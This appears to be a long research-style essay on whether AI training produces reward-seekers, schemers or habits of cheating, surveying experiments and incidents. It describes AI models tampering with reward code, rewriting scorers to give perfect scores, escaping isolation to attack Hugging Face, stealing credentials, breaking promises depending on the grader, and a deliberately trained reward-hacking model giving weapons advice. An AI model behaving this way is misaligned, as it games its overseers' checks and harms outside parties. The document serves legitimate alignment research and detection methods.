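In the idealised case, all four submit the same designs during training, so their scores can't explain why training would produce one rather than another. An AI that only wants good cells scores as well as the four if the grader is accurate, but scores lower wherever the grader rewards something else.

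Redwood Research suggests two other influences on which motive training produces. First, a single goal that applies everywhere gets strengthened in more situations than a narrow habit does, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. Second, a schemer has to reason about whether seeking selection still serves its long-term goal. In training the answer is always yes, so this reasoning never changes what the AI does and may disappear. That would leave an AI that wants selection for its own sake.

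This is a plausible argument for expecting fitness-seekers more than schemers, but it is a conjecture about networks. Unused reasoning disappears only if something wears it away, such as regularisation or later learning that reuses the same part of the network.

### Wanting the score and wanting to be chosen

Reward is only one of the factors that determine which AI a company uses. The engineers may also test several versions, discard any that behave badly and retrain the rest. An influence-seeker takes all of this into account, while a reward-seeker cares only about its score. Suppose the engineers credibly offer the AI a maximum score for a fraudulent solar cell, and it knows that they will never deploy a version that accepts. A reward-seeker would still accept, but an influence-seeker would refuse because accepting would end its chance of being used.

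Another difference is that a typical influence-seeker wants to get through the current round of selection, or through deployment, while a schemer wants power over a much longer period. Redwood Research thinks this difference may not last, because an influence-seeker that could take complete control would know that nobody could replace it afterwards.

Companies could produce influence-seekers by trying to get rid of reward-seekers. If their engineers train against every version they catch chasing its score, they also favour any version that avoids getting caught. Some of these may want to do the task. Others may want reward but distrust the engineers' offers, or may want to be chosen by whatever means work.

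Many common training methods limit how much one step can change the probability of an action, often to about 20 percent, and this could have a similar effect. Consider a gamble with a 1 percent chance of a return of 100 and a safe choice with a return of 0.5. An AI that maximises expected return takes the gamble, which is worth 1 on average. But because of the limit, the rare win strengthens the gamble hardly more than a much smaller win would. A pattern that aims at its own future influence would avoid such bets, and over many steps it could overtake one that aims at reward.

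The argument from unused reasoning also counts against influence-seekers. During training, they get selected mostly by scoring well, so any readiness to use other means may weaken too. Redwood Research notes that this readiness has some use in the company's evaluations, but the same is true for schemers.

Fitness-seekers can also have narrower aims than a score for the whole episode. In basic policy-gradient training, an action at time *t* gets strengthened according to its *return*,

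*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

which is the reward from that point on, with later rewards counting for less. If the only reward comes at the end, an AI that cares about the return on each action behaves like one that cares about the whole episode. But suppose the engineers also score the choice of test method by itself. A pattern that makes this one choice look good, at the expense of the final design, may then gain ground. Redwood Research thinks such an AI might be less likely to seize control, because it would be nearly impossible to do so in a single action.

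### What a model knows before the first reward

These motives require the AI to have some idea of what a grader is, and a language model already has one from its training on text before reinforcement learning.

The value of this head start depends on how often the idea comes up at first. In the earlier example, the AI at first followed the grader once in 1,000 attempts and needed about 2,300 updates to follow it half the time. If it had begun at one in a million, it would have needed about 4,600. If the idea had never come up, no number of updates would have strengthened it.

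The same knowledge also lets a model guess what an unfamiliar grader will check. If a new coding problem comes with a folder of test files, the model can infer that passing the tests probably matters. Højmark and colleagues found that further training on invented articles about what a grader rewards can change a model's behaviour. The articles never show an AI acting on this information, so the model has to infer for itself how to act on it. Text that models read during pretraining could have a similar effect, although the researchers made the invented claims more prominent than they would be in ordinary text.

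Models also need to recognise when the knowledge applies. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs that do real work online to understand that they are AIs in training, because this understanding is useful and the information is easy to find. There are already signs of this understanding. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.8 says that a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. In these episodes, neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning had mentioned grading.

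The corresponding document for Claude Fable 5 reports that unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. We would expect this if attention to the grader increases reward, but suppressing part of a network can also disrupt unrelated abilities.

Redwood Research points out that a model that tries less hard when it thinks training is over will lose reward if it sometimes mistakes a scored task for an unscored one. Training then weakens this tendency, and so may favour acting as if every task counts. The pressure is weak, however, if the model is never as confident during training that a task is unscored as it later is in deployment.

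### Why habits might be enough

Reward-seeking may not become widespread, because a model could first learn many separate tricks that earn most of the same reward. For example, an AI can discover by trial and error that very thin layers score well in a faulty simulator, and training will strengthen that trick without the AI thinking about who wrote the simulator or why. If such tricks earn nine tenths of the reward that attention to the grader would have brought, the advantage in the earlier example shrinks from 0.03 to 0.003. The number of updates needed to reach even odds then rises to about 23,000, assuming that the odds grow in proportion to the advantage.

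Reasoning about graders also takes effort that the AI could spend on the task. Let *m* be the share of attempts in which the grader and the intention differ, *g* the points gained in those attempts by following the grader, and *c* the points lost in every attempt by thinking about it. Attention to the grader pays only if

*m* × *g* > *c*.

In the example *g* is 0.6. If thinking about the grader lowers the score by 0.01 points per attempt, it gives a net gain only when what the grader rewards differs from what the engineers want in more than about 1.7 percent of attempts. With a grader that always rewards what the engineers want, *m* is 0 and attention to the grader only lowers the score. If habits have already cut the advantage to 0.003, it is smaller than the 0.01 points lost.

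Carlsmith considers the need for this kind of extra reasoning an important reason for hope about schemers, which have to connect their long-term goal to the present task and watch for chances to escape. He suggests that developers could make this harder by giving models less time. A terminal reward-seeker avoids most of this reasoning. It still has to work out what the grader will reward, but not necessarily from scratch each time. Redwood Research points out that an AI can reuse earlier conclusions, so long as it behaves as though it were seeking reward. After enough coding problems, it may think to look for the tests with almost no effort.

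Reward is also less visible than the task, since a model normally works without seeing the number that training will later use. That could make it easier for the model to learn to want a passing test than to want reward.

Habits seem most likely to suffice when the tasks are similar, since the AI keeps meeting the same flaws. They help less when each task brings a new flaw. A trick for thin layers, for example, is useless in a simulator that mishandles temperature. A good grader removes the reward for noticing flaws. But an AI that already follows the grader will then do everything the engineers ask, so they can't penalise it except for the time it spends thinking about the grader.

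### What more training would bring

If the selection argument is right, models should pay more attention to their graders as developers train them longer and on more varied tasks, as long as the graders remain imperfect. This attention should carry over to tasks the models have never seen. If developers correct one flaw in a grader, the model should look for another, because it has learned to look for whatever the grader rewards.

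If learned habits are enough to explain the exploits, the exploits should stay close to the settings where the model learned them. The engineers could then remove them one by one, and learning to cheat on software tests should not make a model more likely to consider a grader's views on other matters.

Højmark and colleagues have some evidence against the purely habit-based account. They measured a rise in reward-seeking within one training run, and they also examined two models that had learned to edit test files when Redwood Research trained them on coding problems. Both models had become more responsive to a grader's supposed taste in programming style, which has nothing to do with editing tests. The change was large in gpt-oss-120b and much smaller in Kimi K2.5, so how far a habit of cheating broadens seems to depend on the model or on how strongly the training affected it.

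These results don't show whether the models want reward for its own sake, want to be chosen or have some more distant goal. How an AI reflects on its motives after training may also matter more than further training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* concedes that its model leaves out reflection, which might be the main influence on what AIs want. It compares reflection to human culture, which explains much of what people want that natural selection doesn't. AIs that keep memories, exchange ideas and direct their own learning could change their motives in deployment, after engineers have finished selecting them.

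## What has been seen in experiments and incidents

When a model gets a high score without doing its task, it may have stumbled on an exploit that training then strengthened. It may instead have learned a general habit of cheating. Or it may be pursuing reward, so that its beliefs about the grader decide what it does. All three would look the same on the solar-cell company's test bench as long as one exploit kept working, but they lead to different predictions elsewhere:

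| Explanation | After engineers fix the simulator's error | On a new kind of task | When the AI is sure nobody will score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumbled-on exploit | Keeps submitting thin layers until training weakens the trick | Works honestly unless it hits on another exploit | May still submit thin layers |
| Habit of cheating | Tries other shortcuts | Tries shortcuts like the ones it knows | May still cheat |
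| Pursuit of reward | Looks for whatever scores well now | Works out what the new grader checks | Has no reason to cheat |

### A reset button in a grid world

An agent that stops doing its task once it has an easier way to get reward does not necessarily want reward, and a small experiment shows why. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) trained simple agents in a grid world to fetch a key and open a door. Agents rarely succeed at this early in training, so they also earned a second reward for relieving four artificial needs, which they did by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or opening or closing a door. Metoyer had chosen the strength of each need with a computer search over many training runs. With this extra reward, all 20 agents learned the task.

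Metoyer then trained 20 new agents that could also take a free action that set all four needs to zero. Only 4 of them learned the task. The average success rate over training fell from about 83 percent to 14 percent, below the 29 percent that agents reached with no extra reward. The result counted as "wireheading-like" by criteria that Metoyer had fixed beforehand.

Yet late in training the agents chose the reset on only 7.9 percent of steps, compared with the 14.3 percent expected from picking at random among the seven available actions. Metoyer accepts that a random agent would also have met the criterion for button use, and treats the drop in performance as the main evidence.

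The reward formula explains how the agents could press so seldom and still collect nearly everything. Each need has a level *h* between 0 and 1 and a weight *w*, and the agent's total drive is

*V* = Σ *w* · *h*².

The extra reward at each step is the drop in *V*. Over an episode, these rewards sum to the starting drive minus the final drive. Every need starts at 0.5 and the weights add up to about 2.56, so an agent can collect at most 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. One press of the button at the start gives the agent all of it. Agents with the button collected 0.637 on average, compared with 0.592 for those without it.

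A low rate of pressing therefore doesn't show that the agents were indifferent to the extra reward. But wanting reward doesn't explain why they failed the task, because they would still have been rewarded for completing it. An agent planning to get as much reward as possible would have pressed once and then gone for the key.

A more likely explanation is that the button removed the hints. Once an agent's needs are at zero, picking up the key relieves nothing, so the extra reward no longer guides the agent towards the door. The agents with the button were also still acting almost at random at the end of training, scoring 1.52 on a measure of randomness that runs from 0 to 1.95, while the others scored 0.39. Metoyer did not test this explanation, and it doesn't explain why the agents with the button did worse than agents that never had hints. Still, an agent with no wish for reward could have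 failed in the same way.

The search had favoured needs that helped agents learn, but it included no reset button, so it couldn't reject needs that such a button would satisfy. Similarly, a company that tests its reward only on honest designs can't reject a reward that dishonest designs would satisfy.

### Models that grade themselves

It is easier to explain why the small language models learned to inflate their own grades. Africa and Ting gave them the same self-grading prompt whether or not the grade counted as the reward. The models inflated their grades more when it counted, so the extra inflation came from the grade's control over the reward.

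Inflation was far larger when the models wrote summaries than when they judged whether film reviews were positive, where grades exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that a guaranteed payoff is more attractive when it's unclear what a good answer looks like.

The Mistral model still got about 75 percent of single-digit sums right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting read this as a sign that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. But when the grade was the reward, a right answer earned nothing extra, so the model may have kept an ability it already had.

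These results are consistent with the models finding the exploit by accident, because exploiting it didn't require any beliefs about who was grading. The study tested only two modest-sized models and one very simple way to cheat, so it can't show whether a larger model would look for a subtler way.

### From flattery to editing the reward code

In *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, looked for something closer to deliberate tampering. They trained a model in stages, each offering a worse way to cheat than the one before. At first the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. Later it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. In a final test, which was not part of its training, the researchers gave it a copy of its own code, including the part that computed its reward, and let it make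 changes.

The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730. In seven of those trials, it also hid the tampering. A comparison model, trained only to be helpful, never tried to tamper with its reward in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The model had never been in that setting during training, so some tendency to tamper must have carried over from the earlier stages. When the researchers trained the flattery away, tampering became much rarer but didn't stop, which suggests that the two have a common source even though flattering a user has nothing to do with editing code. Adding the usual training for harmlessness made no significant difference.

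A habit of cheating explains this better than a strong desire for reward does. The researchers had told the model it was in training and given it a private scratchpad for planning, so it had what it needed to tamper deliberately. It tampered less than 0.2 percent of the time, far too rarely to meet Turner's standard for a reward optimiser.

### When cheating spreads

The 2024 researchers had designed their settings to reward dishonesty. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study in a more realistic setting. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, they gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. Anthropic had used these environments to develop Claude.

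The model's misbehaviour spread well beyond programming tests. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, it began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do so. The study is weak evidence about how often a model would discover such cheats by itself, because the researchers supplied the hints, but it is better evidence about what can happen after a model starts using them.

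The goal in that headline doesn't explain all of this behaviour. Pursuing a high score could lead a model to cheat on a test, but there is no obvious reason it would lead the model to help a malicious stranger, unless the model expected a reward for doing so. A habit of taking shortcuts doesn't explain all of it either, since sabotage isn't a shortcut.

*Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* describes similar evidence from Taylor and colleagues (2025), who trained models further on reward hacking in harmless tasks, such as writing poetry or simple code. The models then produced fantasies about setting up dictatorships and encouraged people to do harmful things. The hacks themselves did no harm, so the models can't have learned this by copying harmful examples.

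The same essay proposes that a model that repeatedly cheats during training concludes that its role is to be the kind of AI that cheats, and that acting out this role brings other bad behaviour with it. The main evidence is that MacDiarmid and colleagues could prevent the spread to other bad behaviour by changing what they told the model about the cheating during training. If the cheating alone had been responsible, describing it differently should have made no difference.

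So a broad change of role should be added to the three explanations in the table. If the company's AI learns to submit impossibly thin layers, fixing the simulator removes that exploit, but the AI may also have learned something about what kind of system it is.

### What developers report about newer models

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a *system card* that describes how they tested it. The last section described signs that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 were thinking about their graders without saying so. A model can do this and still answer honestly, just as a student can wonder what an examiner wants without cheating.

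The card for Claude Mythos Preview covers a test of open cheating that uses programming problems with no honest solution, so a model can pass only by cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the card, gives cheating rates of 37.5 and 20.0 percent in the test's two conditions, the lowest of any model in the comparison. Models probably cheat much more often on these problems than on ordinary ones. The test also doesn't distinguish a habit of cheating from an interest in the score.

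The same notes list two cases in which Mythos Preview changed a scoring system so that it always returned a perfect score. This is very close to reward tampering as defined here, but the score came from an evaluation. An evaluation normally measures a finished model and doesn't train it, so a high score there brings no reward. The model may have been pursuing scores wherever it found them, or carrying over a habit from training. These two cases don't show how often it would do this.

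Other examples look more like excessive determination to finish a task. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview searched a machine for user credentials, and that Fable 5 made excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. Both models could have acted this way without thinking about a grader.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest incident so far began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark for cybersecurity skills. Each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a program and bring back a secret string, called a *flag*, as proof. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but agents got around both restrictions and set up a shared message board. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts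 AI models and datasets.

Most of these agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that protect its public products to measure what the models could do.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

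The order of events supports this reading. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. They then believed that a second check would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness, so hundreds of them looked for ways to make a dishonest result look honest. The attack grew out of this work. An agent that only wanted the flag could have stopped much earlier, and one that wanted to use the specified weakness would have gained nothing from faking its use.

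The investigators also had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in getting solutions or records of other attempts. Because the categories overlapped, the classifying agents were also asked to identify each agent's main motive. This was learning about the scorer for about 60 percent and getting solutions or records for about 30 percent.

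These percentages are rough. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications closely. They also found the two motives hard to separate, because a record of someone else's successful attempt can contain both an answer to copy and a clue about what the scorer accepts. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, and copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its work but couldn't rule them out.

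OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives more weight to stolen answers. It describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online, which it treats as ordinary reward hacking. But OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as the independent investigation, adds that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag because of what they believed about the grader. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't make the second check, so the extra attacks didn't improve their scores.

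That mistake suggests that experience with this grader did not shape the behaviour, because the grader never made the check the agents worried about. They had read about the check in the benchmark's published paper. A belief about the grader therefore guided them even though it was false, which is how Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking. Both accounts from OpenAI are compatible with this, but the independent reading fits better with what agents did once they had the flag.

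The agents' choice of tasks also fits a planner that is trying to pass, since tampering becomes more attractive as the chance of honest success falls. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, so the chance of solving one of these honestly was close to zero. They made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which means an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

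But learned habits also played a part. OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs and found that cheating had increased during those that led to the research model. In one case, the company had asked an agent to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but its interface had no way to do that, so it took control of the machine. Training rewarded this agent too, which reinforced both behaviors.

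The wish for a passing score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own task so that others could learn from the result. A few reasoned that their own chances were already close to zero, which explains why they had little to lose but not why they wanted to help. Of the 100 agents whose reasons the investigators classified, 21 mentioned helping their peers. OpenAI lists adopting goals from other agents as one of four patterns behind the incident and thinks that training its models in teamwork may have encouraged the unauthorised communication.

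Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. One refused to join. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none did. Agents also rarely reasoned about hiding from people. At least 20 percent of those in the sample planned to alter the record of their actions, but they planned this to fool the automated scorer. This is what one would expect if the agents were pursuing the score and considered little else.

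### Reckless work on the task

In four incidents at Anthropic, Claude models did similar damage without any apparent interest in a scorer. The models had to find a flag in what they understood to be a simulated network, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet, and they broke into real systems. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

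Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise, tried to escape oversight or worked with other agents. It attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran the model from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, it mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

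This evidence doesn't rule out that the models wanted a high score. Finding the flag was both the task and the way to pass, so a model that wanted either would have behaved in much the same way. But these models showed no sign of the long effort to understand and fool a scorer that distinguishes the Hugging Face case.

Anthropic also had to correct its first account. In July it suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but it later said it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions from what a model wrote about its own beliefs. The same caution applies to the reasons the OpenAI agents gave for joining the attack, although their long effort after they had the flag is evidence that doesn't depend on their words.

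### A model trained to cheat

An incident has no control group, so it can't show what would have happened if the model had never learned to cheat. Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew were open to cheating, and called the result Hacker-Opus. They wanted to see what a normal training run might produce if Anthropic had made less effort to prevent reward hacking.

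The researchers then put Hacker-Opus through simulations of recent incidents. In one based on Hugging Face, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials, searched for the answer key and tried to take over the grader. In another, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face and decided against it on ethical grounds. Hacker-Opus checked that the target seemed real, then went ahead with the attack. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

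Hacker-Opus would also tamper with its reward function, and it gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning focused heavily on getting a high score. Yet it appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader, or when bad behaviour would not have raised its score. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research, or sought reward beyond the current episode.

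This is the clearest case of pursuit of reward in this section. An exploit found by accident would not have led the model to attack another company, and a general habit of cheating would not depend so closely on whether there was a grader to satisfy. In the 2025 study, by contrast, cheating led to sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors. One difference is that the researchers gave the 2025 model hints about how to cheat, but there are other differences, so it isn't clear why that model seems to have taken on a bad role and this one an interest in scores.

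The comparison makes reward hacking during training a plausible cause of the July incident. Qi and colleagues call this conclusion tentative. They chose environments they knew to be flawed and tested the model in simulations, where it might behave differently than it would on a real network. The result is also little evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a model. A developer might not notice such a model, because the researchers found it very hard to tell from normal behavioural tests that anything was wrong with Hacker-Opus.

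## How to tell whether a system is after the task or the reward

The solar-cell company would have the same trouble with its own AI as the researchers had with Hacker-Opus. If a design scores well on the company's test bench exactly when it is good, an AI that wants a good cell and an AI that wants a high score will both submit the best design they can find.

This is an *identification problem*. Both explanations predict the same data, so no amount of that data can show which is right. Suppose the engineers start at even odds. Each test result multiplies the odds by its probability under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. These probabilities are equal, so the odds are still even after 1,000 good cells. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, raises the same problem for honesty. A model that tells the truth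 under test may be honest, may be trying to please whoever rates it, or may be pretending until it gets a better opportunity.

A transcript in which the model mentions its grader may not show whether it was after the reward. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), a paper on an AI system that looks for misbehaviour in transcripts, includes a test in which a small language model answers the same question more than once and an automatic grader favours one option. In one transcript, the model wrote that it chose D because the grader gave D the most points, but D had also been its first answer. Using one general question, the detector caught every real case of switching for the grader, but about 23 percent of the transcripts it flagged were false alarms. To tell whether the grader affected the model's answer, one has to know what the model would have done if it had believed something else about the grader.

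### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues create that comparison by changing what a model believes. In the company's case, the engineers could use a feature that has no effect on efficiency, such as whether a cell is blue or black. They would make two copies of the AI and fine-tune them, which means training them a little further, on thousands of invented reports. In the reports for copy A, the test bench gives blue cells higher scores and the engineers prefer black ones. In the reports for copy B, the preferences are the other way round. Then both copies design cells, and the engineers count the blue ones:

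gap = (share of blue cells from copy A) − (share of blue cells from copy B).

If 70 percent of the cells are blue in copy A and 20 percent in copy B, the gap is 50 points and the AI is following the bench rather than the engineers. A gap of −50 would mean that it is following the engineers, and a gap near zero would mean that neither preference matters much to it. An AI that simply likes blue would choose it equally often in both copies, so that liking would not affect the gap.

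The reports have to cover what the engineers want as well as what the bench rewards. If the AI learned only that the bench rewards blue, it might infer that the engineers like blue too, and choose blue to please them. The researchers ran into this problem, which they call *belief transfer*, in early experiments. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented EU regulation on programming style. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, and it adopted the style. Its behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the experiment couldn't show whom it was trying to please.

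The study used three Python style choices, such as whether to build a list with a loop or a one-line expression called a comprehension. Each choice put two of four authorities in conflict: OpenAI's automated grader, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law, which the researchers expected to matter least. Each side of a conflict got about 4,600 invented documents, including memos, news articles and training manuals, totaling about 10 million tokens (pieces of words). The documents don't describe how AIs respond, so that the model has nothing to imitate.

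A difference in percentage points has a drawback when a habit is already very common or very rare. A model that uses comprehensions 95 percent of the time can increase that by at most 5 points, however much it cares about the grader. The researchers therefore mainly report the gap in log-odds. Write *R*(G likes *f*) for how often feature *f* appears when the grader prefers it and the other authority prefers the opposite, and *R*(D likes *f*) for the reverse. The measure is

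Δ = logit *R*(G likes *f*) − logit *R*(D likes *f*), where logit *p* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

For the blue cells, the odds are about 2.33 (0.7/0.3) in copy A and 0.25 (0.2/0.8) in copy B. The first is about 9.3 times the second, so Δ is about 2.2. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 would make the logit infinite, so the researchers estimate each rate as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *k* is the number of times the feature appeared in *n* answers.

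### Why a sentence in the prompt is not enough

Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would take much less work, and the researchers tried this as well. It worked on models explicitly instructed to favour one authority, where most of the gaps were around 90 points. It also showed that early and late training versions of o3 both leaned towards the grader, but the results were inconsistent on which leaned further. When the conflict appeared in the user's message, the gap between grader and leadership was 50 points for the early version and 48 for the late one, while the gap between grader and users rose from 56 to 69. When the conflict appeared in the system's or developer's instructions, the early version had the larger gaps. In five other prompt-based tests, each version came out ahead twice and they tied once.

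The likely reason is that models recognise a stated conflict between authorities as a test. In one transcript, a late version of o3 worked out that the grader wanted double quotation marks. It then wondered whether the test was about obeying a higher authority even if that lowered its grade, and used single quotation marks to please OpenAI. The model may have been trying to satisfy a second grader that it imagined behind the stated one, even though its choice looks like loyalty to the developer.

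The researchers' case against the prompt version is partly circular, because they expected reward-seeking to grow during training and count it against the prompt version that it didn't show this. They concede that its results would look much the same if the late version were in fact less reward-seeking. A result for GPT-5.5 is more convincing because it doesn't depend on that expectation. When the conflict was in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 points over the leadership and 40 over users. After the researchers added a one-line label that tends to make models think about being tested, the gaps became −9 and −5. Since one irrelevant line can reverse the sign of this measurement, it can't be used to compare models.

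Fine-tuning avoids this by removing the conflict from the prompt. The model reads an ordinary programming task, and any beliefs it has about the grader come from memory. The invented claims are also so odd that a model would probably doubt them if they appeared in a prompt. One is that OpenAI's leadership treats double quotation marks as a commitment.

### Checking the method on models with known aims

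An ordinary model's aims aren't known in advance, so the researchers first fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each to please a different authority: the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. With comprehensions, for example, the model trained to please the grader sided with the grader over users by 81 points.

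The method did less well with the model trained to please users. On three of the four sets of tasks, the model's average gap slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to the original gpt-oss-120b, which already leaned towards the grader, so the training had to work against that. The gap still moved towards users on all four sets. This supports using the method to detect change, but it also shows that a positive gap doesn't prove training made the grader a model's main concern.

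A more independent check used Redwood Research's two cheating models, which the researchers hadn't made and whose exploits the documents never mentioned. On comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. This matches Redwood Research's earlier impression that gpt-oss-120b had internalised what it was taught more than Kimi K2.5 had.

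Fine-tuning can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. The three models with known aims acted for their chosen authority in about 70 percent of a separate set of test cases before fine-tuning on the invented documents, and in about 37 to 46 percent afterwards, although they still favoured that authority most. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b had learned to edit test files, but after the extra fine-tuning it did so in only 2 percent of attempts, the same as the original. It still got past a deliberately impossible test in 39 percent of attempts, compared with 16 percent for the original, so the tendency to cheat survived in another form.

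### The trend during o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four *checkpoints*, saved versions of the model from different points in the training run that OpenAI used to build o3's capabilities. None had received safety training. For each checkpoint, they fine-tuned 36 copies, covering three style choices, six pairs of authorities and both directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these included a moral conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but in this part of the study the researchers looked only at the style of the code.

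Averaged over the 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the grader was compared with the users, the leadership or EU law. The estimated probability that the gap grew rounds to 1.000 in each case. The gaps between other authorities changed much less. If training had merely made the model quicker to act on anything it had read, those gaps should have grown too.

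The figure of 1.000 overstates the certainty because it accounts for chance variation in the model's answers but not for differences between fine-tuning runs. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates varied by only 4 to 6 points, but the runs shared more than 80 percent of their documents. The trend also varied between tasks, and in the ethical dilemmas the grader's advantage over users probably shrank. All four checkpoints come from one training run of one model, so they are weak evidence of how common the trend is.

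The latest checkpoint also mentioned the invented documents more often in its reasoning. On the ten tasks with moral conflicts, the share of answers that mentioned them rose from about 1 to 11 percent among those with the longest reasoning. Better recall of the documents could therefore explain some of the growth in the gap. When the researchers kept only answers that recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each rival. But this filter kept no more than 1.1 percent of the earliest checkpoint's answers on any of those ten tasks, so the comparison rests on very few cases.

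It isn't clear that the difference in recall should be removed. The two sides' documents had the same total length, yet the models mentioned the grader's preferences often and the other authorities' almost never. Thinking of the grader when nothing in the task brings it up is part of reward-seeking. The models with known aims showed a similar pattern. The one trained to please the leadership recalled the leadership's preference almost every time but the preference attributed to EU law only 27 percent of the time. When the researchers trained it on the EU documents alone, it recalled them perfectly, so the documents themselves did not cause the low recall.

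### Honesty that depends on the score

In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues replaced programming style with honesty. The model needed a restricted tool to finish a coding task, but to get access it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use the tool. It could then finish the task only by breaking its promise. One copy of the model had read that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had read the reverse.

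| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise when the grader rewards completion | Breaks its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. In a second experiment, where the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, the effect was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

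The late checkpoint kept its promise most reliably when it believed that the company's leadership wanted the task finished and only the grader rewarded honesty. An engineer who saw only those results would have thought the model was honest. But it broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed that the leadership demanded honesty and the grader did not reward it.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading the invented documents as after, so the results don't show that the documents made the model dishonest. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after reading either set, even the one in which the grader rewards completion. The researchers suspect that reading thousands of pages about honesty and promises makes any model think more about keeping its promises. The absolute rates therefore partly reflect the subject of the documents, and the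 difference between the two copies is better evidence.

These checkpoints also differ from the model OpenAI released. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the released o3 scored lower than checkpoints without safety training. A reader suggested that safety training can remove a drive towards reward, or at least mask it. A contrastive test on the released model could help tell which, since a masked drive should still show up as a gap.

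### What a gap leaves open

A large gap shows that beliefs about the grader affect behaviour, but not why. The method can't distinguish terminal from instrumental reward-seeking, because a model that seeks approval and a model that seeks to avoid retraining both do what the grader rewards. Researchers might be able to separate the two by using the same technique to change a different belief. They could teach one copy of the solar-cell AI that its scores decide whether the company keeps it, and another that the company will keep it whatever it scores. The second copy should stop tailoring its work to what the bench rewards if the AI seeks high scores as a means of staying in use, but not if it seeks them for their own sake. Højmark and colleagues didn't run this experiment.

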